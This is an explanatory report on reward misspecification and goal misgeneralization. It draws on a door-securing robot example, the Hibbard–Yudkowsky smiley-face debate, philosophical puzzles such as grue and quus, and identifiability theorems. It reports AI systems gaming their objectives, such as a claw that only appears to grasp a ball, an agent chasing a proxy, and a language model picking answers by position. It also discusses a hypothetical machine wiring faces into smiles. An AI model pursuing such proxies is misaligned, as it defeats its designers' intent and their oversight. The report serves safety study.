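# Whether Specified Objectives Keep Their Intended Meaning in Rare Deployment Cases

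## What it means for an objective to keep its intended extension

In machine learning, an objective is a measure of success that designers give an AI system, and training adjusts the system until it scores well on it. Designers pick a measure that agrees with what they want in the cases they have thought of. Once deployed, the system encounters other cases, and in a few of them a high score no longer means the designers get the result they wanted. AI safety researchers study these cases because a system can pass every test its designers ran and still competently do the wrong thing in a situation the tests didn't cover.

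In logic, the *extension* of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies, and its *intension* is the rule that picks those cases out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings in the actual world, so they share an extension, but their intensions differ because the world could have contained a featherless biped that was not human. Carnap treated an intension as a function that gives a word's extension in each possible state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that the rules of a language fix the intension, while finding the actual extension may also require checking the facts.

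Two rules can agree on every case anyone has observed and disagree on others, but a difference in meaning doesn't guarantee a disagreement. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" differ in meaning, but every triangle that is one is also the other, so a designer's confusing them would never cause an error. Confusing "human" with "featherless biped" could, because something can be a featherless biped without being human.

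The *intended objective* is what the designers want achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specified objective* is what the system is given, such as a formula, a grader, or a written instruction. Each has an extension, the set of all outcomes that count as success under it, including outcomes nobody has encountered yet. Psychologists also use the word this broadly. In Smith's *Emerging Ideas About Categories*, for example, the extension of "triangle" is all possible triangles. A specified objective keeps its intended extension if the two sets still match outside the familiar cases. This was the issue in an old dispute over whether a machine trained on pictures of smiling faces would learn to value happy people or merely smile-shaped things.

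### A robot and a door

Suppose a robot goes round a building at night and shuts the doors. Its designers want every door secured, but that is awkward to measure, so they reward the robot whenever a sensor in the door frame reads "closed". On 999 doors in 1,000, the latch catches and the door is secure. On the remaining one, the latch is broken, so the door sits in its frame and the sensor reads "closed", but anyone could push the door open. The robot can discover a broken latch by tugging the handle, and each door also has a bolt that the robot can slide by hand.

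| Sensor reading | State of the door | Reward | Do reward and intention agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed" | secured | paid | Yes; this is nearly every door the robot shuts |
| "closed" | not secured | paid | **No: the distinguishing case** (broken latch, 1 door in 1,000) |
| "open" | not secured | withheld | Yes; the door stands ajar |
| "open" | secured | withheld | No, but assume the sensor never fails in this direction |

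The security of the door is the *intended property*, and the sensor reading is a *surface feature* that usually accompanies it. "Make the sensor read closed" is a *proxy* because it requires the same behaviour as the intended objective for most doors but not all possible ones. People also look past surface features when they use everyday categories. Smith describes research in which people insist that an animal with bird DNA and bird parents is still a bird, even if nothing else about it is birdlike.

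This report uses several terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the numbers, here 1 when the sensor reads "closed" and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that the robot uses to choose actions from what it observes. The *training distribution* describes how often each kind of door comes up while the robot learns, and the *deployment distribution* describes how often each comes up in use. A difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. When designers cannot write a usable formula for the reward, they often ask people to judge examples of behaviour, then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The policy learns from the predictions.

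*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a situation as non-distinguishing when every policy that is best by the proxy is also best by the true goal. On a door with a sound latch, any way of getting the sensor to read "closed" also secures the door, so training there cannot penalise a robot for pursuing only the sensor reading. On the broken door, some policies that are best by the sensor leave the building open, but a robot that happened to slide every bolt would satisfy both objectives. The definition therefore calls such cases "possibly" distinguishing. A broken door with no bolt, which the robot could not secure by any action, would not distinguish the objectives, because every behaviour would be equally good by the true goal.

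### Where the meaning can slip

The most obvious place to look is the written reward function, which rewards the broken door. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to correspond to what its designer actually prefers. The designers may not have known that latches break, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes that kind of uncertainty from specification uncertainty. Designers who knew everything about latches would still have to work out what they mean by "secured", such as whether a door counts if a strong child could force it, or whether it should stay bolted during a fire. Until they do, they are in effect uncertain which piece of code expresses their own preferences. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers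 could work this out with enough time, which seems optimistic for objectives much vaguer than securing a door.

Using a reward model shifts the difficulty to the labels and to what the network learns from them. Suppose the designers replace the sensor with a reward model trained on photographs of doors that people have labeled as secured or not. Some labels may be wrong, because a door with a broken latch can look secured in a photograph. Ngo and colleagues describe a real case in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Even if every label is correct, the reward model may still be wrong about doors with broken latches if none of the photographs showed one and the network learned to recognize "door flush with frame" instead of "door secured".

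More careful labelling helps only with what the labellers can see. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a variable latent when it is hidden from the person asking the questions, and point out that feedback cannot depend directly on it. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, but the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. If the score depends only on the report, "no wind" still counts as correct. Only a score that uses another source, such as a second station, favours a system that ignores the jammed gauge.

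The last place where an objective can lose its intended extension is the policy itself. Suppose the designers repair the reward completely by fitting a sensor inside each latch or bolt and rewarding the robot only for doors that are truly secure. They then train it in a new building where every latch works. "Secure the door" and "make the frame sensor read closed" now earn identical rewards on every door, so which one the robot ends up pursuing depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learner to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy uses simpler features than the intended goal or is achieved more often along the way. In their best-known experiment, an agent trained to reach a coin at the end of a level still ran to the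 end when the coin was elsewhere. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that the same thing can happen to a language model whose training answers are all correct, since its model learned the position of the right answer, which was option A.

### Wrong reward or wrong lesson

*Reward misspecification* means that the specified objective differs from the intended one. *Goal misgeneralization* means that the reward was right in training, but the system learned to pursue something else and does so competently in new cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain from the ideal objective (what the designers wish for) through the design objective (what they build with) to the revealed objective (what best describes the system's behaviour). Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and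 design objectives, and misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Official usage is much the same, with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describing the first as an imperfect proxy and the second as learning incorrect general lessons from the training data.

The definitions overlap more than they appear to. If the robot is trained in the new building with the original reward, which relies on the frame sensor, every reward it receives is deserved, which sounds like misgeneralization. But the reward function would also have rewarded the robot for a broken door if there had been one, which is misspecification. The two can be separated by checking what the function would reward if the rare case were included in training. If it rewards the robot when the door is unsecured, the reward is at fault, and training on more broken doors will only reinforce the error.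 If it does not, the reward is sound, and the robot can learn from the added doors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing cases, but concede that in practice rewards may be misspecified in those cases.

A reward model that learned "flush with frame" from correct labels is hard to classify in this scheme. The reward model's own error is one of generalization, but the policy trained on its output receives a wrong reward, so the case counts here as misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together, when a system receives an imperfect goal and then generalizes badly from it.

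With real systems, the evidence needed to tell whether the reward was wrong or the model learned an unintended goal from a correct reward is often missing. Shah and colleagues leave open why InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was wrong.

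### Failures of goal and failures of capability

A robot that jams its wheels on the doormat leaves the door unsecured, but we wouldn't say it had the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish failures of capability, where an agent stops doing anything sensible in new conditions, from failures of goal, where it keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose. Shah and colleagues say a system has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there can be viewed as performing some task well. Used this way, the word doesn't imply that the system has desires, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

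Whether a system had the capability to do the right thing is harder to judge. Shah and colleagues offer a provisional test, under which a model is capable of a task if tuning it to perform the task well takes little training compared with learning the task from scratch. If the robot starts bolting doors with broken latches after a handful of demonstrations, it already had the skill but was pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues require this capability for a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues do not. A robot that works purposefully but has no arm to reach the bolt could therefore count as misgeneralizing under Langosco and colleagues' definition but only as incapable under Shah and colleagues'.

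Cases where the system lacked information need separate treatment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "mistake" for harm that the system did not know it would cause, where "know" covers anything predictable from the system or its training. Its example is a system that tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not mentioned it. If the robot could not tug the handle or detect a bad latch in any other way, leaving the door would be a mistake in this sense.

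Better skills and information fix incapacity and mistakes, but they may not fix a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues show why with a system that plans by combining a learned model of how the world responds with a learned model of reward. Improving the world model reduces blunders, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Rare in training, rare in use, rare but costly

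A case can be rare in training, in deployment, or in both. If the repaired reward is in place and 1 training door in 1,000 has a broken latch, a robot that ignores latches misses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Broken latches may still be common in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on shifts where distinguishing cases are almost absent from training but make up almost all of deployment, as if the robot moved from the new building to a derelict warehouse. The reverse is also possible, since designers can fill a simulator with broken latches that the robot will seldom meet in use.

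The expected loss from a fault is its frequency times its average cost. Suppose the robot leaves 1 door in 100 ajar, and each open door costs 5 euros of a guard's time. Suppose also that 1 door in 1,000 has a broken latch and is left unsecured, which leads on average to 10,000 euros of theft. The common fault then costs 0.05 euros per door and the rare one costs 10 euros, 200 times as much. Researchers often measure such losses as *regret*, the difference between the best result achievable in a situation and the result the policy achieves, averaged over situations in proportion to how often they occur.

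Marklund and colleagues object that regret, which compares an outcome with the best possible one, does not distinguish a system that helps less than it might from one that does harm. They propose comparing the outcome with a baseline, which is what would have happened with no system deployed. A system that does worse than the baseline is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, since even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it. They therefore add a much lower reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want, and grade a catastrophe by how far the outcome falls from the baseline towards it. By this standard, a robot that misses 1 door in 1,000 may still be well worth having if the doors used to stand open all night, but it may be worse than having no robot if it replaced a guard who tried every handle.

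We need to answer two questions about a rare case: whether the specified objective gives the right verdict there, and whether training gives the learner any evidence of which verdict is right. An objective that uses only the frame sensor gives the wrong verdict on a door with a broken latch, no matter how many such doors the robot trains on. If the reward is perfect but every latch in the training building works, the robot gets no evidence of which verdict is right for a broken one.

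## Conceptual arguments: whether examples can fix the boundary of a concept

Designers can't show a robot every door it will meet, so they have to hope it learns the right rule from the doors they do show it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, similarly hoped that a machine could learn the right rule from examples of human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that a machine could match all of those examples and still value something else.

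### Happy people and smiley faces

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected the idea of controlling intelligent machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a machine much cleverer than its makers would find the loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as a source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. Today we would call the simple machine a reward model. Hibbard warned that a machine maximizing average happiness might learn to bring about the deaths of unhappy people, and he suggested a mother's love, which values each child separately, as a better model.

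In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted this proposal and asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any person, and that tiny smileys would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

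Yudkowsky (2006), replying in the same thread, denied that extra intelligence would help. A learner uses its intelligence to fit whatever criterion it was trained on, so a network the size of a galaxy could learn the same wrong rule as a small one. Programmers also have no occasion to label a molecular smiley while the machine is too weak to make one. Once it can, the vast number of tiny smiles it could make far outweighs its programmers' frowns.

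Yudkowsky (2006) made the more important reply six days later, in a second email to Hibbard. He pointed out that telling two pictures apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. A computer can easily tell them apart by comparing pixels, but nothing in the pixels marks a picture as a good example of a smile. Suppose researchers want a network to sort cloudy days from sunny ones, and in their photographs tanks happen to appear only on cloudy days. If the network learns to detect tanks, the researchers will think it stupid, although a team that wanted a tank detector would have been delighted to get the same result from the same photographs and labels.

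Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* uses the term "magical category" for the mistake he attributes to Hibbard. A magical category is a simple word, such as "happy" or "good", that designers expect to specify all the behaviour they want. Yudkowsky also raises a separate objection. Suppose the machine learned to identify exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. It would behave well as long as pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles, but with enough power it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. It would fail despite identifying smiles correctly, because a smile is only a surface feature and the intended property is happiness.

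Hibbard had by then abandoned the hard-wired recognizer. In his 2004 design, one set of processes keeps learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward, while another learns how to act. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem from smiles to agreement, since a machine could mass-produce things that resemble a programmer saying yes. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) conceded that the 2001 proposal might cause a machine to alter people so that they express more happiness. In his remedy, the machine predicts a possible future and uses its model of each person, as that person is now, to rate it. Altering people would then not raise the rating unless their present selves approved. The concession addresses the wired faces but not the argument about smileys.

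### Counting the concepts that fit the labels

That argument relies on counting possible concepts. It treats a concept as its extension, the set of objects it includes. Suppose a learner describes photographs by three yes-or-no attributes: whether the thing in the picture has a smile, whether it is a person, and whether the scene is indoors. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts.

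A teacher now labels six of the eight cases. Smiling people count as happy, indoors and out, while unsmiling people and unsmiling objects, such as boats and cars, do not. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so six labels reduce 256 to 4. These four concepts differ only in how they classify smiley faces, which the teacher has never shown the learner.

| Concept that fits all six labels | Smiley indoors | Smiley outdoors |
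|---|---|---|
| A smiling person | no | no |
| Anything with a smile | yes | yes |
| A smiling person, or a smiley indoors | yes | no |
| A smiling person, or a smiley outdoors | no | yes |

Two of the four concepts include the indoor smiley and two exclude it. In general, if there are *n* kinds of object and the teacher has labelled *k* of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ concepts remain, and exactly half of those include any given unlabelled object. A learner with no preference among concepts therefore learns nothing about unlabelled objects. Yudkowsky applies this to black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, so the number of concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

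So any learner that generalizes must have an inductive bias, and an obvious candidate is a preference for short descriptions. In the small case, this preference leads to the wrong concept, because "anything with a smile" uses one attribute and "a smiling person" needs two. It would lead to the right one if the teacher also marked an indoor smiley as not happy, because only "a smiling person" and the longer "a smiling person, or a smiley outdoors" would then fit the labels.

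Restricting the concepts a learner may consider can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* uses the example of good days for tennis, described by sky, temperature, humidity and wind. There are 24 kinds of day and 16,777,216 possible concepts, but only 109 if the learner considers only rules that fix some attributes and ignore the rest, such as "warm and humid". Adding a fifth attribute raises the 109 to 325, and nine examples may be enough to identify one of these, provided each example rules out half of the remaining concepts. However, the restriction excludes rules such as "sunny or warm", and if the true rule is excluded, no number of examples will lead the learner to it.

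Yudkowsky illustrates a bad bias with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classifies 100 photographs held back from training. The Pentagon then finds it no better than chance, because the tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. Yudkowsky says he never traced an original source. The writer Gwern Branwen and several others also tried and failed, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects conflicting versions going back to 1992. In one, the network responds to the angle of the shadows, and in another, to how the film was developed. The most likely origin is a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker at a 1960s conference. The story explains the problem well enough, but it is not evidence that the problem occurs. The experiment by Langosco and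 colleagues, in which the agent ran past the coin, is much better evidence.

### Grue and quus

Philosophers had reached similar conclusions before anyone trained a network on photographs. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Nelson Goodman asked what separates valid predictions from invalid ones, and invented the word "grue" to show how hard the question is. A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

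Goodman argued that whether a word seems contrived depends on the vocabulary we start with. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition mentions a time. But let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, and would think "green" contrived. Goodman's solution, which he called entrenchment, was that we may rely on "green" because people have used it in many past predictions, and nobody has used "grue". A machine has no such history with human words unless its data or its designers supply one. The starting vocabulary also determines which rule a preference for short descriptions selects. "Anything with a smile" was the shorter rule only because the learner's list of attributes had an entry for smiles. With an entry for "smiling person" instead,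 the intended rule would have been shorter.

Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, looks like the same argument but has a different target. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) presents it roughly as follows. Suppose you have never dealt with numbers larger than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. All your past sums fit both rules.

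Goodman asks which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus rather than quus, a function that matches addition in every case you have worked out but differs in others. The sceptic allows you a perfect memory and complete access to your own mind. If you cite a general instruction you gave yourself, the sceptic can reinterpret its words. If you cite your disposition to give the sum, the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for you to have any disposition to add. The simplicity of addition gives an observer good reason to guess that you meant it, but Kripke did not think simplicity could be what makes it true that you did. He also thought it insane to conclude that nobody ever means anything, and philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

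The designers of an AI system don't need to resolve that argument. Even if they meant something definite by "happy", the learner still has to find out what they meant, and so it faces Goodman's problem.

### What the count leaves open

The arithmetic shows that labels alone don't select a concept, but a particular learner may still select a good one. A child who learns "smile" from a few hundred faces has just as many possible concepts to choose from, yet doesn't conclude that smiles happen only indoors. The child avoids this mistake because of biases toward some concepts over others. The dispute with Hibbard is therefore about whether a machine's biases resemble ours in the cases that matter, which can't be settled by counting possible concepts.

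There is some evidence that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. In 2008 he gave, as an example of a hopeless plan, training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. Networks that learned from records of games now play competent chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a network to judge positions. Chess is a favourable case, though, because its rules determine who won every game. Designers can therefore generate as many correct labels as they like, which they can't do for happiness because they have no such rule for it.

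Hibbard's reply about accuracy is also partly right. As he said in 2006, even simple networks can learn to distinguish smileys from human faces. They do so when someone includes both in the training data with different labels, which gives them the seventh label from the small case above. But someone has to think of the smiley first, and Yudkowsky's claim was always about the cases nobody thought of.

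Language models seem to avoid this difficulty because they learn from large amounts of text in which people have already drawn many distinctions. They correctly classify molecular smiley faces as not being human happiness, and Yudkowsky's critics treat this as evidence that his prediction failed. It does show that a learner can acquire the human boundary in this case without a designer labelling it. But the test is weak, because the essay and years of argument about it are on the public web and the answer may have been in the models' training data. A fairer test would use distinctions that people draw immediately but have never written down.

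The same models also show that a model can share our concepts and still learn an unwanted rule. The language model that learned to choose option A had the concept of a correct answer, but it selected answers by their position rather than their content.

### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

When Hibbard said that a superintelligence would not be fooled, Yudkowsky took him to mean that it would know what its makers really wanted. Yudkowsky thought this was irrelevant because the code is the machine itself, not a set of instructions that the machine can review and return if they seem mistaken. For example, the night-time robot might be able to report, if asked, that a latch is broken and the door is not secure. If its training rewarded only the frame sensor, it might still move on to the next door.

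A correct answer about smileys is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Developers train language models partly on human ratings. A model that wanted people to be happy would reject the molecular smileys, and so would a model that wanted high ratings, because the raters reject them too. On this question the two objectives call for the same behaviour, so the answer cannot tell us which one the model has. (Proofs about goals that training cannot tell apart put this in exact terms.)

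Critics reasonably respond that "text that people rate highly" is itself a category with a complicated boundary that depends on human values, and that models have learned it well enough to please raters in conversations nobody planned. If examples can convey that boundary, it is hard to argue that they can't convey others like it. Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that working out what raters like is a capability, and that he never doubted a superintelligence would have it. Both sides can be right. The critics have shown that models can learn a difficult human category from examples, at least over the range of conversations people have had with them, but a system that has learned the category won't necessarily pursue it as a goal.

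The effect of this knowledge depends on where it sits in the system. If designers use a language model as the grader, its judgement that a smiley is not a happy person becomes part of the specified objective, and the reward is correct in that case. This improves on Hibbard's recognizer and bears directly on reward misspecification. If the knowledge is instead in the policy, the policy may use it to predict what people want without aiming to provide it. A grader that is right about smileys may also still misjudge other strange objects, and a policy that searches for the highest score is likely to find the ones it gets wrong.

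### Considerations that left no trace in the labels

*Magical Categories* contains a stronger argument that does not depend on counting. It concerns Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to withdraw her feeding tube. Yudkowsky imagines training an AI on correctly labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether ending Schiavo's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece lived for years with a working heart and lungs but a ruined brain. The considerations that trouble us about Schiavo did not influence the Greek labels, and so, Yudkowsky argues, no induction from those labels can recover them.

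The smiley case differs from this one because the teacher who labelled the photographs already had a view about smileys and would have given it if asked. One extra label would convey that view, and a learner with a human-like bias might not need even that. A Greek labeller had no comparable view to convey. A million more photographs from the same period would not help, because none of them would contain the troubling combination. A better bias would let the AI guess what a Greek might have said, but the guess would come from the bias rather than the labels.

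Yudkowsky's argument holds for the narrow data set he describes, but it weakens as the data come to include people's reasons as well as their verdicts. Greek writers argued about what makes a life worth living and what we owe to the helpless, and an AI trained on their writing would have something to reason from. Present-day language models have also been trained on what people said about Schiavo herself, which includes all the considerations but also the disagreement.

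### When the features break down

Before modern medicine, a person who permanently lost consciousness soon stopped breathing too, so the word "dead" covered both conditions. Life support made it possible for one to occur without the other. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this kind of change *model splintering*. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he defines it as what happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. *Concept extrapolation* means carrying the goal over to the new model of the world.

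Sometimes a concept has only one plausible successor. Physicists had to revise "energy" when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but hardly anyone doubts which quantity in the new theory continues the old one. "Temperature" has two plausible successors, the physicist's quantity (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and how hot or cold something feels. The two mostly go together in everyday life, so people using the old word did not have to specify which they meant.

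Splintering makes the counting problem worse, because it adds attributes that the teacher did not know about. Suppose the teacher correctly labels all eight kinds of photograph, so that "a smiling person" is the only concept that fits the labels. The learner then becomes able to notice a fourth attribute, whether someone has wired the mouth into place, and so distinguishes 16 kinds instead of eight. The mouths were free in all the old photographs, so the eight wired kinds have no labels, and 2⁸ = 256 concepts fit the teacher's labels, as many as before the teacher labeled anything.

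Armstrong describes a system that earns reward from pictures in which smiling people are labelled "happy" and unsmiling people "sad", with the label written on the image. As long as face and text always agree, the system does not need to determine which one its reward depends on. Then it learns to change the text, and can produce images of unsmiling people labelled "happy". Armstrong wants a system to detect at that point that the two features no longer match, and to list the candidate objectives that fit its old data instead of continuing with the one it was using. People could then choose between the candidates, or the system could act cautiously until they do.

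Generating the candidate objectives is difficult because any picture contains hundreds of features. Armstrong describes a task in which a handwritten zero above another zero is labelled "zero", and a one above another one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any single curve of either zero would predict the labels equally well. The system can learn which features are worth separating from further pictures without labels. If many of them show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits are the useful candidates. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the system needs different candidates. Unlabelled data can therefore narrow down the possible objectives, which the counting argument did not take into account. But it can't identify which candidate the designers meant, and it doesn't help if the system never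 encounters the combination that matters.

Armstrong is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about choosing among the hypotheses that fit the examples. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is always that the goal is to make such videos, because they are what earned the reward. But for a system with a decent model of the world, "real people being happy" fits nearly as well, and much better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. Designers might therefore need only to rule out the first hypothesis, and the next best would be roughly what they want. Armstrong calls this a strong belief that he has not proved. I think the weak point is "roughly", because people with faces wired into smiles, or on a drug that makes them feel content, are also close to the data.

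### Cases where people have no settled verdict

In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most concepts about the physical world have an *open texture*, meaning that no definition can settle in advance how they apply to every possible discovery. Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size. Or suppose chemists find a substance that passes every test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The rules of language don't determine whether the animal is still a cat or the substance is gold, so we would have to decide. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a speaker can remove from a word like "heap" by specifying a number of grains.

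The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, made by people who were thinking of cars and buses. A child then brings an electric toy car. The rule's makers wanted a peaceful park, but they never weighed peace against children's pleasure in such toys. Hart argues that their aim was itself incomplete, and that whoever rules on the toy car makes that aim more definite. Even someone who could read the makers' minds perfectly would therefore not have found an answer about the toy car.

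*The New Riddle of Induction* describes definitions as developing in the same way. We try to define "tree" to fit the things people already call trees, then use the definition to decide cases that usage doesn't settle. Sometimes we even change usage to fit the definition, as when we stopped counting whales as fish.

Rare cases therefore need different remedies depending on whether people already agree about them. Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that a molecular smiley is not a happy person, and disagreed only about whether a machine would classify it the same way. Designers can convey a judgment like that with a label, a better grader or a more human-like bias. In the Schiavo and toy car cases, more labels would require labellers to decide the question themselves, and they may decide differently. If the designers then train on the majority's answer, the reward function will look definite about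 a question that people have not settled. Until they settle it, regret has no agreed value, because nobody can say which outcome was the best achievable.

People can also change their verdicts on cases that once seemed settled. Armstrong's favourite example of successful extrapolation goes from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He sees a fairly straight line of argument between them, even though the conclusion contradicts what the writers intended. A machine that had recovered the writers' intended extension exactly would have kept women from voting. Hibbard also worried about changing values, which complicate his remedy for the altered faces. A machine that judges every future by today's values will keep serving those values after people have outgrown them. Hibbard therefore has the machine periodically relearn human values from people who by then have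 been living with its earlier decisions.

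## Formal results: what training data leave undecided

Even when people agree about every case, so that there is one correct reward, a learner has to infer it from the situations it meets in training. Several theorems describe how much those situations leave undecided. Many of these theorems hold even with unlimited data, because more examples of familiar situations add no information about unfamiliar ones. With finite data, the training sample may also miss the case that matters.

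### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl and colleagues define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals when the goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. This ambiguity is harmless if the goals still agree in deployment, so the researchers add a second condition, substantial divergence. A goal diverges substantially from the true goal if, on some possible distribution, every policy that is optimal for it performs very badly on the true goal.

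The night-time robot satisfies both conditions if it loses a little reward for each second it spends at a door. In the new building, where every latch works, the goals "secure the door" and "make the frame sensor read closed" both favour shutting each door and moving on. In a derelict warehouse where every latch is broken, "secure the door" favours sliding the bolt, but the sensor goal still favours moving on, which leaves every door unsecured. Without the time penalty, the goals would not diverge substantially, because sliding every bolt would satisfy both.

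The ambiguity lemma concerns a training method that may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the training environment is ambiguous between the true goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may output an agent that competently pursues the divergent goal on new distributions. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the sensor goal everywhere, including in the warehouse. In training, this agent is also optimal for the true goal, because the two goals have the same optimal policies there. The method may therefore output this agent, which then fails in the warehouse.

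The lemma depends mainly on the words "may output any agent", which describe a learner with no inductive bias among optimal agents, much like the learner in the smiley example that had no preference among concepts. The lemma gives no probability that training goes wrong, and a real learner might favour either goal. The result also depends on which goals are possible. If the designers knew that the robot could end up only with one of these two goals, training it in one building with broken latches would end the ambiguity. That training would not exclude a third goal, such as securing doors only in buildings that people still use, if both training buildings were in use.

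Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to human feedback using the example of a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Every label in training is correct. Later the system judges code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The objectives "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" had the same optimal policies in training, so a method that does not favor one optimal agent over another may produce an agent with either objective.

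### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers had already met this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a learner tries to infer what reward an agent is pursuing from its behavior. The agent is usually a person showing a machine what to do, but designers are in the machine's position when they watch a trained system to infer what goal it has learned.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the basic theorem in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it. It assumes a known environment and an agent that behaves optimally. A list of rewards R, one for each state, is then consistent with the agent's policy if and only if, for every action a,

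(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and Pₐ contains the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect when starting from each state. The inequality therefore means that the agent would not gain in any state by taking action a once and then going back to its policy.

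Many different lists pass this test. If every state has the same reward, the left side is zero whatever the agent does, so no observation can exclude an agent that is indifferent to everything. Shifting and rescaling the rewards also changes nothing, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call these *representational* ambiguities and regard them as superficial. *Experimental* ambiguity is more serious, and arises when rewards that really differ would produce the same behaviour in the environment being observed. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y instead, which shows that it values y and gives some idea of how much.

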